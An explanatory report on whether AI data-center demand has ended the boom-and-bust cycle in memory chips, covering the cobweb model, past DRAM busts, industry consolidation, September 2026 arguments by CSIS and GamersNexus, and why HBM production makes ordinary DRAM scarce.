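# Has AI Demand Ended the Boom-and-Bust Cycle in Memory Chips?

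## What is the memory price cycle, and what causes it?

The memory price cycle is the recurring swing between shortage and glut in the market for memory chips, which store data in computers, phones and servers. Prices can double in a few months during a shortage, and manufacturers earn unusually high profits. When there is a glut, prices can fall below the cost of making the chips, and manufacturers lose billions of dollars. These swings date back to the 1970s and come at irregular intervals.

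Memory is in short supply in late 2026, mainly because of demand from AI data centers. A survey by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*, found that the prices makers negotiate with their regular buyers for ordinary working memory rose by 93 to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. Many analysts and investors are betting that the market has fundamentally changed, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*. People have made that bet several times before, and the results are a large part of the evidence for judging this one.

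### The chips and how makers sell them

DRAM is the fast memory where a computer, phone or server keeps the data it is using. It loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of connected DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. It takes more factory capacity per bit than other DRAM. All other DRAM, including the DDR4 and DDR5 in PCs and servers, is conventional DRAM.

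Manufacturers make all of these on silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs, and usually measure a fab's capacity in wafers per month. Buyers pay for bits, though, and the number of bits on a wafer keeps changing. Samsung's newest DRAM process gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than the process two generations older, if the same share of chips works. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a history and forecast from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives that figure to show how much supply can grow without new buildings.

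Memory has two prices. Makers and their regular buyers negotiate the contract price, usually each quarter. The spot price is the open-market price for immediate purchase, and it tends to change sooner when supply or demand shifts.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate DRAM. Together they took 87.6% of branded DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Silicon Almanac's sum of TrendForce's figures. CXMT, a Chinese company, took 9.5%.

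### How a shortage turns into a glut

A boom usually starts with a new use for memory, such as Windows in 1993. Earlier PCs had shown mostly text, and the new graphical software raised the typical PC's DRAM from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, as Patel and colleagues recount. Memory makers had added little capacity during the long slump that came before. Their fabs were soon running at full capacity, prices jumped, and gross margins at the leading suppliers rose well above 50%.

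At that point, the high price leads every maker to add capacity. During 1995 and 1996, the chip industry announced roughly 50 new fabs. Fabs take years to build, so the new capacity comes too late to ease the shortage. Samsung needed two years from breaking ground at Pyeongtaek in 2015 to mass production, and Micron now expects its first Idaho fab to take nearly five. Because the makers invest at about the same time, their new output also arrives together. In the mid-1990s, it arrived while yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) was also improving rapidly, and prices fell by more than 60%.

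Prices fall so far partly because standard memory is interchangeable. One maker's DDR5 does the same job as another's, so a buyer with several offers takes the cheapest, and a maker with unsold chips can compete on little except price.

The other half of the explanation is the cost structure of a fab. Suppose a chip costs $1.00 to make, of which 45 cents is depreciation on buildings and machines already bought, and 55 cents is materials, power and wages. At a market price of 70 cents, the maker loses 30 cents on each chip. If it stops production, it loses 45 cents for each chip it would have made, because the depreciation continues. It therefore loses less by running as long as the price is above the cash cost of 55 cents. That sets the floor under the price, well below the full cost of $1.00.

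Micron's accounts for fiscal 2023 show this. In *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023), Micron reported that its chips had cost $1.4 billion more to make than they brought in. Its operations still generated $1.56 billion in cash. The largest item in the difference was $7.8 billion of depreciation and amortization, an accounting cost that required no cash payment that year.

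Memory makers do cut output in a slump, but they do it late. Patel and colleagues put the share of capacity in use at about 95% in a strong boom and as low as 50% in a serious slump. G. Dan Hutcheson, a veteran chip-market analyst, gave several reasons for the delay in *Memory Gluts*, published in Chip History in 2015. Depreciation is highest just after an investment spree, so cutting output spreads a very large fixed cost over fewer chips. That raises the cost per chip, which companies use to judge their managers. Cutting output also risks losing market share. Storing the chips and waiting is even worse than cutting output, because memory loses value on the shelf. And a manager who loses money because the market fell is politically safer than one who chose to give up share.

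Supply can keep growing even during the slump. Makers continue moving to denser processes when demand weakens, because each new process lowers their cost per bit. The move also adds bits to a market that already has too many.

The glut ends as losses lead makers to cancel projects and drive some of them into bankruptcy. Demand then catches up, and the industry enters the next surge with too little capacity. Micron's spending on plant and equipment, for example, fell from $12.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2023, shortly before AI demand took off.

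### The cobweb model

Economists described the same pattern in hog prices. In a 1926 US Department of Agriculture bulletin quoted by Silicon Almanac, G. C. Haas and Mordecai Ezekiel explained that high hog prices encourage farmers to raise more hogs, which push the price down when they later reach the market. Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938) generalized this to goods whose output responds to price only in the next period. The theorem is named after the cobweb shape that price and quantity trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

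The algebra is short. Set the normal price at 1.0 and let x be the deviation from it. Producers choose this period's output by last period's price: output exceeds normal by s times last period's x. Buyers take less when the price is high: they buy d times this period's x less than normal. The market clears only if the two quantities match, which gives

x(now) = −(s/d) × x(last period)

The minus sign makes the price alternate between above and below normal. The ratio s/d determines how large each swing is relative to the one before.

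If the ratio is 0.8 and a shortage pushes the price to 2.0, the price is 1.0 above its equilibrium of 1.0. The next deviation is −0.8, so the price drops to 0.2. Producers then cut back, and the price recovers to 1.64. It next falls to 0.49, rises to 1.41, and keeps swinging closer to 1.0, with each deviation 80% as large as the last. One surge in demand therefore produces a series of booms and busts without any further shocks.

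The swings repeat forever if the ratio is exactly 1 and grow if it is higher. With a ratio of 1.2, a small shortage that lifts the price to 1.2 is followed by prices of 0.76, 1.29, 0.65, 1.41 and 0.50. By the ninth step the formula gives a price below zero, so something outside the model has to stop the swings before then. Ezekiel stated the condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a given percentage change in price. Swings shrink if supply is less elastic than demand, repeat if the two are equal, and grow if supply is more elastic.

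There is no agreed figure for the elasticity of the memory market, which Patel and colleagues call a matter of hot debate. But the effect of the delay in adding capacity can be tested in a simulation. In one by Silicon Almanac, demand grows 2% a quarter, apart from a single year-long surge of 7%, and makers order more capacity when the price is high. If new capacity appears at once, the price settles to within 10% of cost by the fifteenth quarter, but if a fab takes two years to build, the price is still swinging between 0.77 and 1.31 times cost in the last four years of the run. The simulation uses invented numbers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of real swings, but it does isolate construction time as a cause.

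The cobweb model leaves out a good deal, and some of what it leaves out bears directly on whether AI has changed anything.

The cobweb model's biggest omission is that producers can learn from past cycles. Ezekiel's producers assume in every boom that today's price will last. Later economists replaced them with producers who adjust their forecasts, and then with producers who make no systematic errors. Economists still disagree about whether real price cycles come from bad forecasts or from an accumulation of unpredictable shocks. Memory executives do know about the cycle. SK hynix did nearly the opposite of what the cobweb model predicts when it announced a new fab in September 2022, as the market was sliding. It explained that it was building for an upturn in 2025, which did come.

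However, knowing about the cycle doesn't necessarily help makers avoid it. In *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, a study of DRAM from 2006 to 2014, Lee (2015) argues that makers expanded even though they should have seen the 2008 glut coming. They had to cut cost per bit faster than their rivals to survive, which meant building bigger and adopting each new process early. Any maker that held back alone would have ended up with higher costs and the same glut. On this account, better forecasts would not have prevented the bust, because the makers' mistake was collective.

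The model also leaves out inventories. In a shortage, buyers order more than they need. Patel and colleagues write that buyers placed double and triple orders during the Covid-era chip shortage, and that the makers could not tell real demand from panic. When such buyers no longer fear running short, they stop ordering and use up their stocks, so orders fall much further than actual memory use. In *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, Hutcheson (2025) counts 31 weeks of memory in inventory by the first quarter of 2023.

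The "normal" price also falls below 1.0 as technology improves. Lee gives the example of a 4-megabit DRAM chip that sold for around $40 when volume production began and about $2 within four years. A maker that doesn't improve its technology is soon selling at a loss. This effect has weakened a lot. DRAM density rose roughly a hundredfold per decade in the industry's best years but only about twofold over the past decade, so prices now depend more on how much capacity the makers build.

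Finally, producers' losses should make real cycles settle more readily than the crude cobweb theory implies. *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem* (1967) argues that in any cycle that doesn't die down, these losses must outweigh producers' extra profits over time, and that this must eventually change how they respond to prices. In DRAM, much of the settling happened through bankruptcies.

### The busts from 2008 to 2023

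The bust of 2008 began with a shortage. In 2006 PC makers underestimated their own sales, particularly in China and other emerging markets, and Samsung had switched some production from DRAM to NAND flash after agreeing to supply Apple. DRAM ran short, so its manufacturers expanded. Most kept expanding after prices started falling at the beginning of 2007, in what the press called a game of chicken. In the last quarter of 2007 the industry had an operating loss of nearly $3 billion, compared with a profit of $3.4 billion a year earlier, according to a report by the research firm iSuppli carried in Silicon Semiconductor.

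The price of a standard 1-gigabit chip fell further in 2008, from $2.29 to $0.58, against a cash cost of about $1, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2008). That was below even the level at which it pays to keep a fab running. Samsung still aimed to double its bit output in a year, and serious production cuts started only that September. TrendForce put the industry's losses at more than $8 billion for the first three quarters, while iSuppli put operating losses for the whole year at $7 billion. In the fourth quarter, the industry's operating margin was minus 65%, and even Samsung, which had the lowest costs, lost money, according to iSuppli in Silicon Semiconductor's *DRAM downturn shows no favouritism*.

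Governments and banks kept some capacity alive that losses would otherwise have closed. Hynix (now SK hynix) got $550 million from its creditor banks, and Taiwan prepared a fund of 100 billion Taiwan dollars. The German maker Qimonda came close to a €325 million rescue by the state of Saxony, its parent company Infineon and a Portuguese bank, but the parties could not finish the deal in time. Qimonda filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009, blaming the massive drop in DRAM prices and the disappearance of financing, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Qimonda files for insolvency*. In response, TrendForce's *DDR2 1Gb price may surge up to 1.2* (2009) forecast the same day that the price of a 1-gigabit chip might surge to between $1.20 and $1.50, which would help the remaining makers.

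Elpida, the last DRAM maker in Japan, took longer to fail. It lost 178.8 billion yen in the year to March 2009, restructured with government approval, and made a profit in each of the next two years. Then PC demand weakened, DRAM prices fell again and the yen reached a record high. Elpida lost almost 99 billion yen in three quarters of 2011, with some 144 billion yen of repayments falling due from March 2012, according to its trustees' *Notice of Investigation Report* (Sakamoto and Kobayashi, 2012). It petitioned for reorganization on 27 February 2012. In its announcement, reproduced in Silicon Semiconductor's *Elpida Announces Bankruptcy*, Elpida traced the trouble to the industry's investments of 2006 and 2007, which means the bankruptcy came about five years after the overbuilding. Micron, which had lost $1.03 billion in fiscal 2012 according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Elpida*,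 bought the company in 2013.

The next big fall came in 2019, after a boom in memory for cloud servers. DRAM sales dropped 37.1% and NAND sales 25.9%, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures published by Design & Reuse. The number of memory chips sold rose slightly, so nearly all of the fall came from lower prices. Gartner (2020) put the DRAM decline at 37.5% and attributed it to oversupply. For SK hynix, the fall does not seem to have been a bust in the sense of prices at or below the cost of production. Asia Economy's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix* reported that the company had no quarterly operating loss between the third quarter of 2012 and the fourth quarter of 2022. Sales had been high enough before the 2019 fall that the company still made a profit.

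In 2023, Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion. It wrote down $1.83 billion of inventory and made a net loss of $5.83 billion. SK hynix (2024) reported an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won for the year, as revenue fell 27%. Micron cut the number of wafers it started by close to 30% from the 2022 peak.

The 2023 bust fits the cobweb model less well than the 2008 bust does. The makers had been fairly careful after 2019, and during the pandemic they mostly upgraded existing fabs. The bust came instead from a fall in demand after buyers had stocked up. The timing of the busts also fits the model only loosely. With a two-year delay, the model predicts a full cycle of about four years, but the busts of 2008, 2012, 2019 and 2023 were four, seven and four years apart. Lee defines the cycle as having no identifiable period, which seems right.

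### From twenty makers to a few

In the mid-1990s there were about 20 major DRAM suppliers. By May 2022 there were six, according to the research firm IC Insights, and the largest three had made 94% of DRAM sales in 2021. Each bust helped reduce the number of suppliers. A maker with old equipment has a higher cost per bit, so it loses more money in a slump. It then cannot afford the next manufacturing process, and its cost disadvantage grows. The strongest maker can keep investing through the slump. Samsung repeatedly did so while its rivals were cutting back, and came out of each downturn with a larger market share.

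Earlier busts had also driven firms out of the industry, but new ones had replaced them. American firms gave way to Japanese ones in the 1980s, and those gave way to Samsung in the 1990s. According to Lee, the difference this time was the cost of entry. A factory of the minimum efficient size cost $4 million in 1971, when Intel could enter the business as a start-up, and $3 billion in 2004. Lee argued that taming the cycle took both a bust severe enough to drive out the weak firms and entry costs high enough to keep others from replacing them. With three makers left, each could restrain its own expansion and count on the others to do the same. He noted that no new firm had entered DRAM between 2000 and 2014.

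One has entered since, and CXMT's 9.5% of revenue is a direct problem for the second half of that argument.

### Earlier claims that the cycle was over

The idea that consolidation would calm the market is at least two decades old. Around the start of the 2000s, the technology news site CIOL carried a prediction that three or four companies would soon control DRAM and that prices would fluctuate less as a result. The prediction about consolidation was correct. Hutcheson admits he made similar predictions in 2000 and 2008.

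After Elpida's collapse, the claim became close to conventional wisdom. In late 2014, TrendForce expected profits to remain stable under the new oligopoly. McKinsey's *Memory* reported that the sector's operating margins had stayed above 15% since the second quarter of 2013, and credited structural changes such as fewer competitors, more varied demand and "more rational player behavior". Lee went furthest and wrote of cyclicality disappearing from the industry. Hutcheson, by now a sceptic, responded to such claims in June 2015 by saying that a DRAM glut was already under way. He argued that consolidation dealt only with supply, while gluts begin when demand slips. Even on supply, he said, DRAM companies had a habit of promising restraint in public and expanding in secret. Micron posted a net loss the following year.

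The claim returned during the boom of 2017 and 2018, now with AI as part of the explanation. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Micron CEO Touts End of Volatile Memory Cycle as Shares Surge* (2018) that data centers and artificial intelligence had muted the swings in demand, while technical difficulty was slowing the growth of supply. He saw "a structural change" and "a stable environment". Micron (2018) was a little more cautious, telling investors to expect cyclicality "more dampened than in the past". *Is this time different for the DRAM market?* (De Maesschalck, 2018) reports that Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told an interviewer in September 2018 that consolidation would make the industry far more stable than ever before. In 2019, DRAM sales fell by more than a third.

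The same thing happened in 2022. Micron announced that it would not increase its wafer output for the foreseeable future and would rely on denser chips for growth. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Oligopoly Woes* took this as the clearest sign yet that memory had gone from a commodity to an oligopoly, though it also warned of unsold PCs and weak phone sales in China. Micron's revenue halved in the following fiscal year as demand fell, even though the company had promised exactly the discipline the theory called for.

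Consolidation seems to have made slumps rarer for a while, but Micron's losses suggest it did not make them milder. SK hynix went ten years without a quarterly loss, which would have been hard to imagine in the 2000s, and no large maker went bankrupt in 2023. But Micron lost $1.8 billion on sales of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2009, at the low point of the chicken game, and $5.83 billion on sales of $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, long after most of its competitors had gone. Both losses were about 38% of sales.

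By 2026 Mehrotra was again arguing that AI had broken the old pattern, according to Webull's *'No AI Without Memory'*. Someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) disagreed: "Same cycle, except bigger amplitude." Much of Mehrotra's argument, including his point about data centers, is the same as in 2018. But the shortage is far more severe this time, and Micron now has binding multi-year supply agreements, which it did not cite in 2018.

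## What did CSIS and GamersNexus argue in September 2026?

Two publications discussed the memory-chip cycle in September 2026. One is a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The other is from GamersNexus, a website and video channel that reviews PC hardware, and it focuses on multi-year supply agreements.

### The CSIS report

In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, published on 17 September, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell (2026) attribute the shortage to AI demand for HBM. They say this demand is changing the memory market and leaving many industries short of chips. They treat the shortage mainly as a U.S. policy issue that raises questions about investment and supply chain resilience.

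They also raise the risk of future overcapacity, which is how most past busts began. So despite the report's title, they don't treat the cycle as safely over. The concern is slightly surprising coming from them, because their report belongs to *America's Semiconductor Edge*, a CSIS programme that promotes the investment needed to strengthen American chipmaking, and a glut would make that investment harder to justify.

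### The GamersNexus article

Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) published *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* as a video on 21 September and as an article on 29 September. They angrily blame the manufacturers, who they say have "finally figured out how to suppress the market's previously cyclical pricing nature". They write that manufacturers do this by committing more output to fewer customers for longer, now signing agreements of three to five years and allocating 50 to 70% of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers.

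Most of their evidence comes from what the companies told investors, which is a good source for what they are doing. The shift to long agreements is real, but it had not gone as far by September as the article implies. The range of 50 to 70% mostly describes plans. Samsung said it intended to put 60 to 70% of its capacity under long-term contracts, while Micron's 16 agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM at the time. Burke and colleagues also quote Western Digital's chief executive on agreements running to 2031, but Western Digital has sold hard drives rather than flash memory since it spun off SanDisk in 2025.

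The article also makes a weaker claim than its title. It says in the subheading that the cycle "may" finally be broken, and later that AI demand "could" keep supply tight enough to hold prices up for years. GamersNexus has its own interest in memory prices because it funds its work partly by selling merchandise to PC enthusiasts, who now face an average price for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit that has risen by 363% in a year.

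### The argument step by step

Taken together, the two publications suggest a chain of reasoning:

1. AI demand grows faster than the supply of memory.
2. HBM takes factory capacity that would otherwise produce conventional DRAM.
3. Long-term agreements fix how much the largest customers buy, and sometimes the price.
4. With those sales secured, the makers escape the next bust.
5. Ordinary buyers lose the cheap phase that used to follow each shortage.

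CSIS and GamersNexus both hold that AI demand has caused the memory shortage, and few people dispute it. Burke and colleagues cite price rises by Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Nintendo and Sony. They also quote Tim Cook, on his last earnings call as Apple's chief executive, comparing memory prices to a "100-year flood". That comparison suggests a rare event more than a permanent change.

CSIS and GamersNexus differ somewhat on where the capacity is going. Shivakumar and colleagues single out HBM. An earlier CSIS paper, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, reports that all three large makers acknowledge favouring HBM, and that SK hynix has raised its profit margins by shifting furthest from other DRAM to HBM. Burke and colleagues describe a broader diversion of memory to data centers, which also buy conventional DRAM and solid-state drives. The difference matters in a downturn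 because HBM is built to suit a particular processor, while much of the rest is standard memory that makers could offer to other buyers if data centers stopped buying it.

Burke and colleagues make the case about contracts. Long-term agreements seem to have favoured large customers on price so far. In July, *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) reported that these deals were capping the price of server DRAM. JP Morgan, quoted by Burke and colleagues, likewise thinks the agreements may keep costs manageable for hyperscalers while leaving memory makers much less able to supply chips for consumer goods.

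The two publications disagree most about whether the memory makers will escape the bust. Burke and colleagues think they may. Shivakumar and colleagues' warning about overcapacity suggests otherwise, as does some of the evidence in the GamersNexus article. The article reports that the Chinese maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue by six percentage points in a year, and that another Chinese company, YMTC, is now among the top three NAND makers by shipments. The large makers' contracts don't limit either company's expansion.

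Even if memory makers escape the boom-and-bust cycle, ordinary buyers may still get periods of low prices. Suppose the industry produces 100 units of memory, with 65 going to customers under contract and 35 to everyone else. If demand from everyone else drops by 10 units, the contract customers still take their 65, but the other buyers want only 25 of the remaining 35 at the old price. If makers keep producing 100 units, the price has to fall far enough for those buyers to take 40% more than they wanted. Without contracts, the surplus would be spread across all buyers, who would want 90 units and have to take only 11% more.

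Contracts could therefore protect the makers and still make consumer memory cheaper in a glut, just as they make it more expensive in a shortage. Consumers would lose the cheap phase altogether only if the makers held back the output they haven't committed or the shortage continued. Burke and colleagues mostly rely on the shortage continuing, so their conclusion about consumers is a forecast about AI demand and depends less on the contracts than the article suggests.

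### What the makers intend

Burke and colleagues also write that the makers want to "eliminate the future low point for prices, especially for consumers", and that pushing people towards rented cloud computing "sort of seems like the endgame".

Samsung has said it wants a steadier business, which supports part of this argument. On an earnings call quoted in the article, it blamed past cycles on swings in demand for consumer products. It hoped that more "backlog-driven business", meaning orders customers have signed for but not yet received, would "significantly enhance the stability and visibility of our business". Samsung gains if investors believe this. Its account of past cycles is also selective, since the fall in prices in 2019 followed a boom in memory for cloud servers. By the time of the call, Samsung had signed agreements with the world's five largest data center customers, so its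 backlog makes it less dependent on consumers but more dependent on continued spending by a few companies.

There is much less evidence that the makers specifically want consumers to pay more. In a statement quoted by OSnews, Micron said it closed Crucial, its consumer brand, to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". PC Gamer's *Micron says it's not to blame for its high memory prices* reported that Christopher Moore, a Micron vice president of marketing, later denied that the makers were to blame for consumer prices. He said Micron was still trying to help consumers but "through different channels", and pointed to the growth of data centers. Moore was defending his employer, but his account and the closure of Crucial both fit a company that follows the most profitable demand. Such a company would sign the same contracts whether or not it cared about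 PC prices.

A finding of collusion would be stronger evidence. GamesRadar+'s *Amidst a price fixing lawsuit, Micron has signed agreements* reports that Micron was facing a lawsuit over alleged price fixing when it signed its 16 agreements, but the lawsuit is only an allegation. The agreements' effect on consumers doesn't depend on the makers' motives. They could leave too little memory for everyone else even if the makers wanted only predictable revenue.

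### What the industry says about the next downturn

At the groundbreaking of SK hynix's HBM plant in Indiana on 27 August, the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he saw no clear signs of a downturn and expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

Kwak also argued that the next downturn would probably bring slower growth or a flat market instead of a sharp fall. Memory used to be "essentially 100% a commodity business", he said in remarks reported in *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026). Every company made the same products for the same market, so none could predict demand well or adjust its output properly. With HBM, the maker and the customer develop the product together from an early stage, so the maker learns sooner what the customer will need.

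He said challenges could appear once the industry has passed an AI peak, according to 钛媒体's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, a Chinese news report. Seong (2026) reports in *Kwak No-jeong* that he also said market conditions further out are hard to predict.

One problem with Kwak's argument is that SK hynix can learn what a customer plans to buy by working closely with it, but the customer can be wrong about how much it needs. During the pandemic, for example, buyers ordered far more than they needed. An AI company that overestimates its own growth would lead its memory supplier to overestimate demand too.

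The other is that Kwak was describing demand, and a gentle change in demand can still cause a sharp fall in price. The number of memory chips sold rose slightly in 2019, yet DRAM revenue fell by more than a third. Prices depend on how demand compares with supply. If makers have built fabs because they expect fast growth, flat demand is enough to produce a glut. HBM could add to the glut, because makers that moved wafers back from HBM to conventional DRAM would get more bits from each wafer.

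Kwak has strong reasons to be optimistic in public. SK hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and customers who expect a shortage until 2030 are more likely to sign long agreements. The company had listed its shares on Nasdaq seven weeks earlier, and the U.S. government is supporting the Indiana plant with $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans. But SK hynix is also risking its own money. Its board had just approved about 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion) of investment through 2031. This is good evidence that the company believes in the demand, though memory makers also believed in the demand during earlier booms.

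Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, had gone further than Kwak on the day of the Nasdaq listing, saying that the chip industry had left the old cycle of shortage and glut behind, according to the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 (*최태원 "반도체, 옛날같은 사이클로 안움직인다…공급 늘려야"*, 2026).

Some buyers agree. A Lenovo executive told a supercomputing conference in June that the market "will never be like it was last year" (Killian, 2026, *Lenovo says the 'RAMageddon' is the new normal, outlines survival guide*). Higher memory prices raise Lenovo's own costs, but the forecast could also help it sell servers, because customers who expect memory to stay expensive have less reason to postpone a purchase.

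### Three meanings of a "broken" cycle

These people are not all predicting the same thing. A "broken" cycle could mean:

- A longer boom. Prices stay high for longer than in earlier cycles, but an ordinary bust may still follow.
- A shallower bust. Oversupply still pushes prices to the cost of production or below it, but the makers lose less than they did in 2023.
- No bust at all. Prices may come down from their peak, but oversupply doesn't push them as low as the cost of production.

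The claim of a longer boom will be the easiest to check. Memory prices were already climbing in September 2025, so prices still far above cost in 2028 would mean this boom had outlasted the one in 2017 and 2018. Forecasts for 2027 already conflict. In July, Kwak expected that year to bring the worst memory shortage ever, according to TrendForce. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). TrendForce itself forecasts that prices will stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

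A longer boom could well lead to a worse bust, because it gives makers more time and money to build fabs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three large makers will generate $1.3 trillion of free cash flow (money left after paying for investments) from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Bryant (2026), in *Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble*, considers such profits a warning sign. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that a rally in memory stocks stalled in July because investors worried about a possible new glut.

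A shallower bust has the most support among analysts. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes memory as "still fundamentally cyclical" but becoming less so, because most HBM is not a commodity. The firm's DRAM update adds that long-term agreements may moderate the swings. Kwak's forecast implies at least this much moderation. The next downturn will show whether customers keep taking and paying for what they agreed to buy, and whether the makers' losses stay well below the 38% of sales that Micron lost in fiscal 2023. A single mild downturn would not be conclusive, though, since SK hynix stayed profitable through 2019 and then made a heavy loss in 2023.

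The claim that there will be no bust at all, which Chey asserts and Burke and colleagues fear, is the hardest to establish. A few good years would prove little, since SK hynix had gone ten years without a quarterly loss before the last bust. Stronger evidence would be prices staying above cost when demand weakens after the new fabs have opened. Until then, the best sign would be makers adding capacity only when customers have committed to buying the output. In July, however, Chey said his priority was to expand production wherever possible.

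## How does AI demand for HBM make ordinary memory scarce?

Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary memory such as DDR5 from the same kind of wafer, but a gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5. Each wafer switched to HBM therefore removes more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM. AI companies also worsen the shortage by buying ordinary memory in huge quantities, and in 2026 those purchases seem to have raised prices more than the shift to HBM did.

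### How makers build HBM

Every memory chip starts as a die, one of the many identical rectangles that a maker cuts from a finished wafer. DDR5 dies sit side by side on a module, which plugs into a socket a few centimetres from the processor. For HBM, the maker grinds the dies thin and bonds 8, 12 or 16 of them into a stack. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry power and signals up and down the stack. A base die at the bottom passes data between the DRAM dies and the processor.

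A packaging company then mounts several stacks beside the AI processor on a layer, usually made of silicon, with very fine wiring. The short distances leave room for far more connections. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections, while a standard DDR5 module has 64. At 8 gigabits per second on each connection, the stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second, roughly forty times as much as a DDR5 module running at 6.4 gigabits per second on each connection. AI processors need this speed because a language model has to read a large part of its stored parameters for each piece of text it produces, and the processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

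### Why HBM needs so many wafers

The vias and the circuits that serve all those connections take up die space that a DDR5 design could use for storage. HBM dies are therefore larger than DDR5 dies with the same number of bits, so fewer bits fit on a wafer.

Makers also lose more of what they produce, because one faulty layer can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. If each layer has a 99% chance of being added without a fault, 89% of 12-layer stacks work (0.99¹²). At 98% per layer, 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks work. *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026) puts yields on 12-layer stacks of HBM3E, the previous generation, as low as 75%, which would mean that about 97.6% of layers succeed. That estimate is only a rough guide, because Morehead writes as an investor and makers rarely publish their yields.

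These effects multiply. Suppose an HBM die needs twice as much silicon per bit as DDR5 and 75% of stacks work. The maker then needs about 2.7 times as much wafer area per working bit (2 ÷ 0.75). If stricter testing before stacking also rejects 10% of the dies that would have passed as DDR5, the ratio rises to about 3.

Published estimates are similar or higher. Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising with each generation (Otto, 2026, in *Micron*). TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives roughly three to four times. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, estimates four times for HBM and 1.7 times for GDDR7, the memory on graphics cards.

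Suppose a maker has 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of conventional DRAM, and moves 20 of them to HBM. At a ratio of three, it now produces 80 units of conventional DRAM and 6.7 units of HBM. Conventional output has fallen by 20% and total output by about 13%, even though the fab processes as many wafers as before. At a ratio of four, total output falls by 15%.

HBM's real share of wafers is close to the one in the example. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take about 22% of the three large makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, and 30% by the end of 2027. TrendForce expects HBM to supply only 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 and 13% in 2027. Those figures imply that HBM needs about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. That is a little below the other estimates, perhaps because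 TrendForce compares HBM with all conventional DRAM, including older products with fewer bits per wafer.

HBM could absorb nearly all of the industry's growth in 2027. Commercial Times put DRAM capacity growth at only 10–15% a year. If capacity grows that slowly in 2027 while HBM's share rises from 22% to 30%, the capacity left for conventional DRAM will end the year between 1% lower and 3% higher.

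But HBM can't explain the shortage of 2026 by itself. Even if total capacity had not grown, the rise in HBM's share of DRAM wafers from 18% to 22% would have taken only about 5% of the wafers for conventional DRAM. A 5% cut can raise prices a lot when buyers have no substitute, but a near-doubling of prices in one quarter suggests demand for ordinary memory was rising as well.

### How much ordinary memory AI uses

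The extra demand began when AI companies moved from mostly training models to running them for many users. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that cloud companies responded by building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. Aggressive extra orders for RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, drove up contract prices for conventional DRAM in late 2025.

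AI agents have also added to demand for ordinary memory. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, between which it may run code, search files or query a database. Most of that work happens on ordinary processors (CPUs) with ordinary server memory. According to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), general-purpose servers with RDIMMs remain the main memory platform for agents. Nvidia has also designed its own CPU, Vera, to run agents' tools and databases, as Otto describes.

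TechInsights sees the balance in data centers moving from about one CPU for every four AI processors towards one for each. Suppose each AI processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM and each CPU has 512 gigabytes of DDR5, an invented figure because servers vary a lot. For every four AI processors, the amount of HBM would stay at 1,152 gigabytes, while the amount of DDR5 would rise from 512 to 2,048 gigabytes. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, the total number of wafers needed for this memory would rise by about 39%, with all of the increase going to conventional DRAM. Demand for DDR5 can therefore quadruple without any more AI processors being sold.

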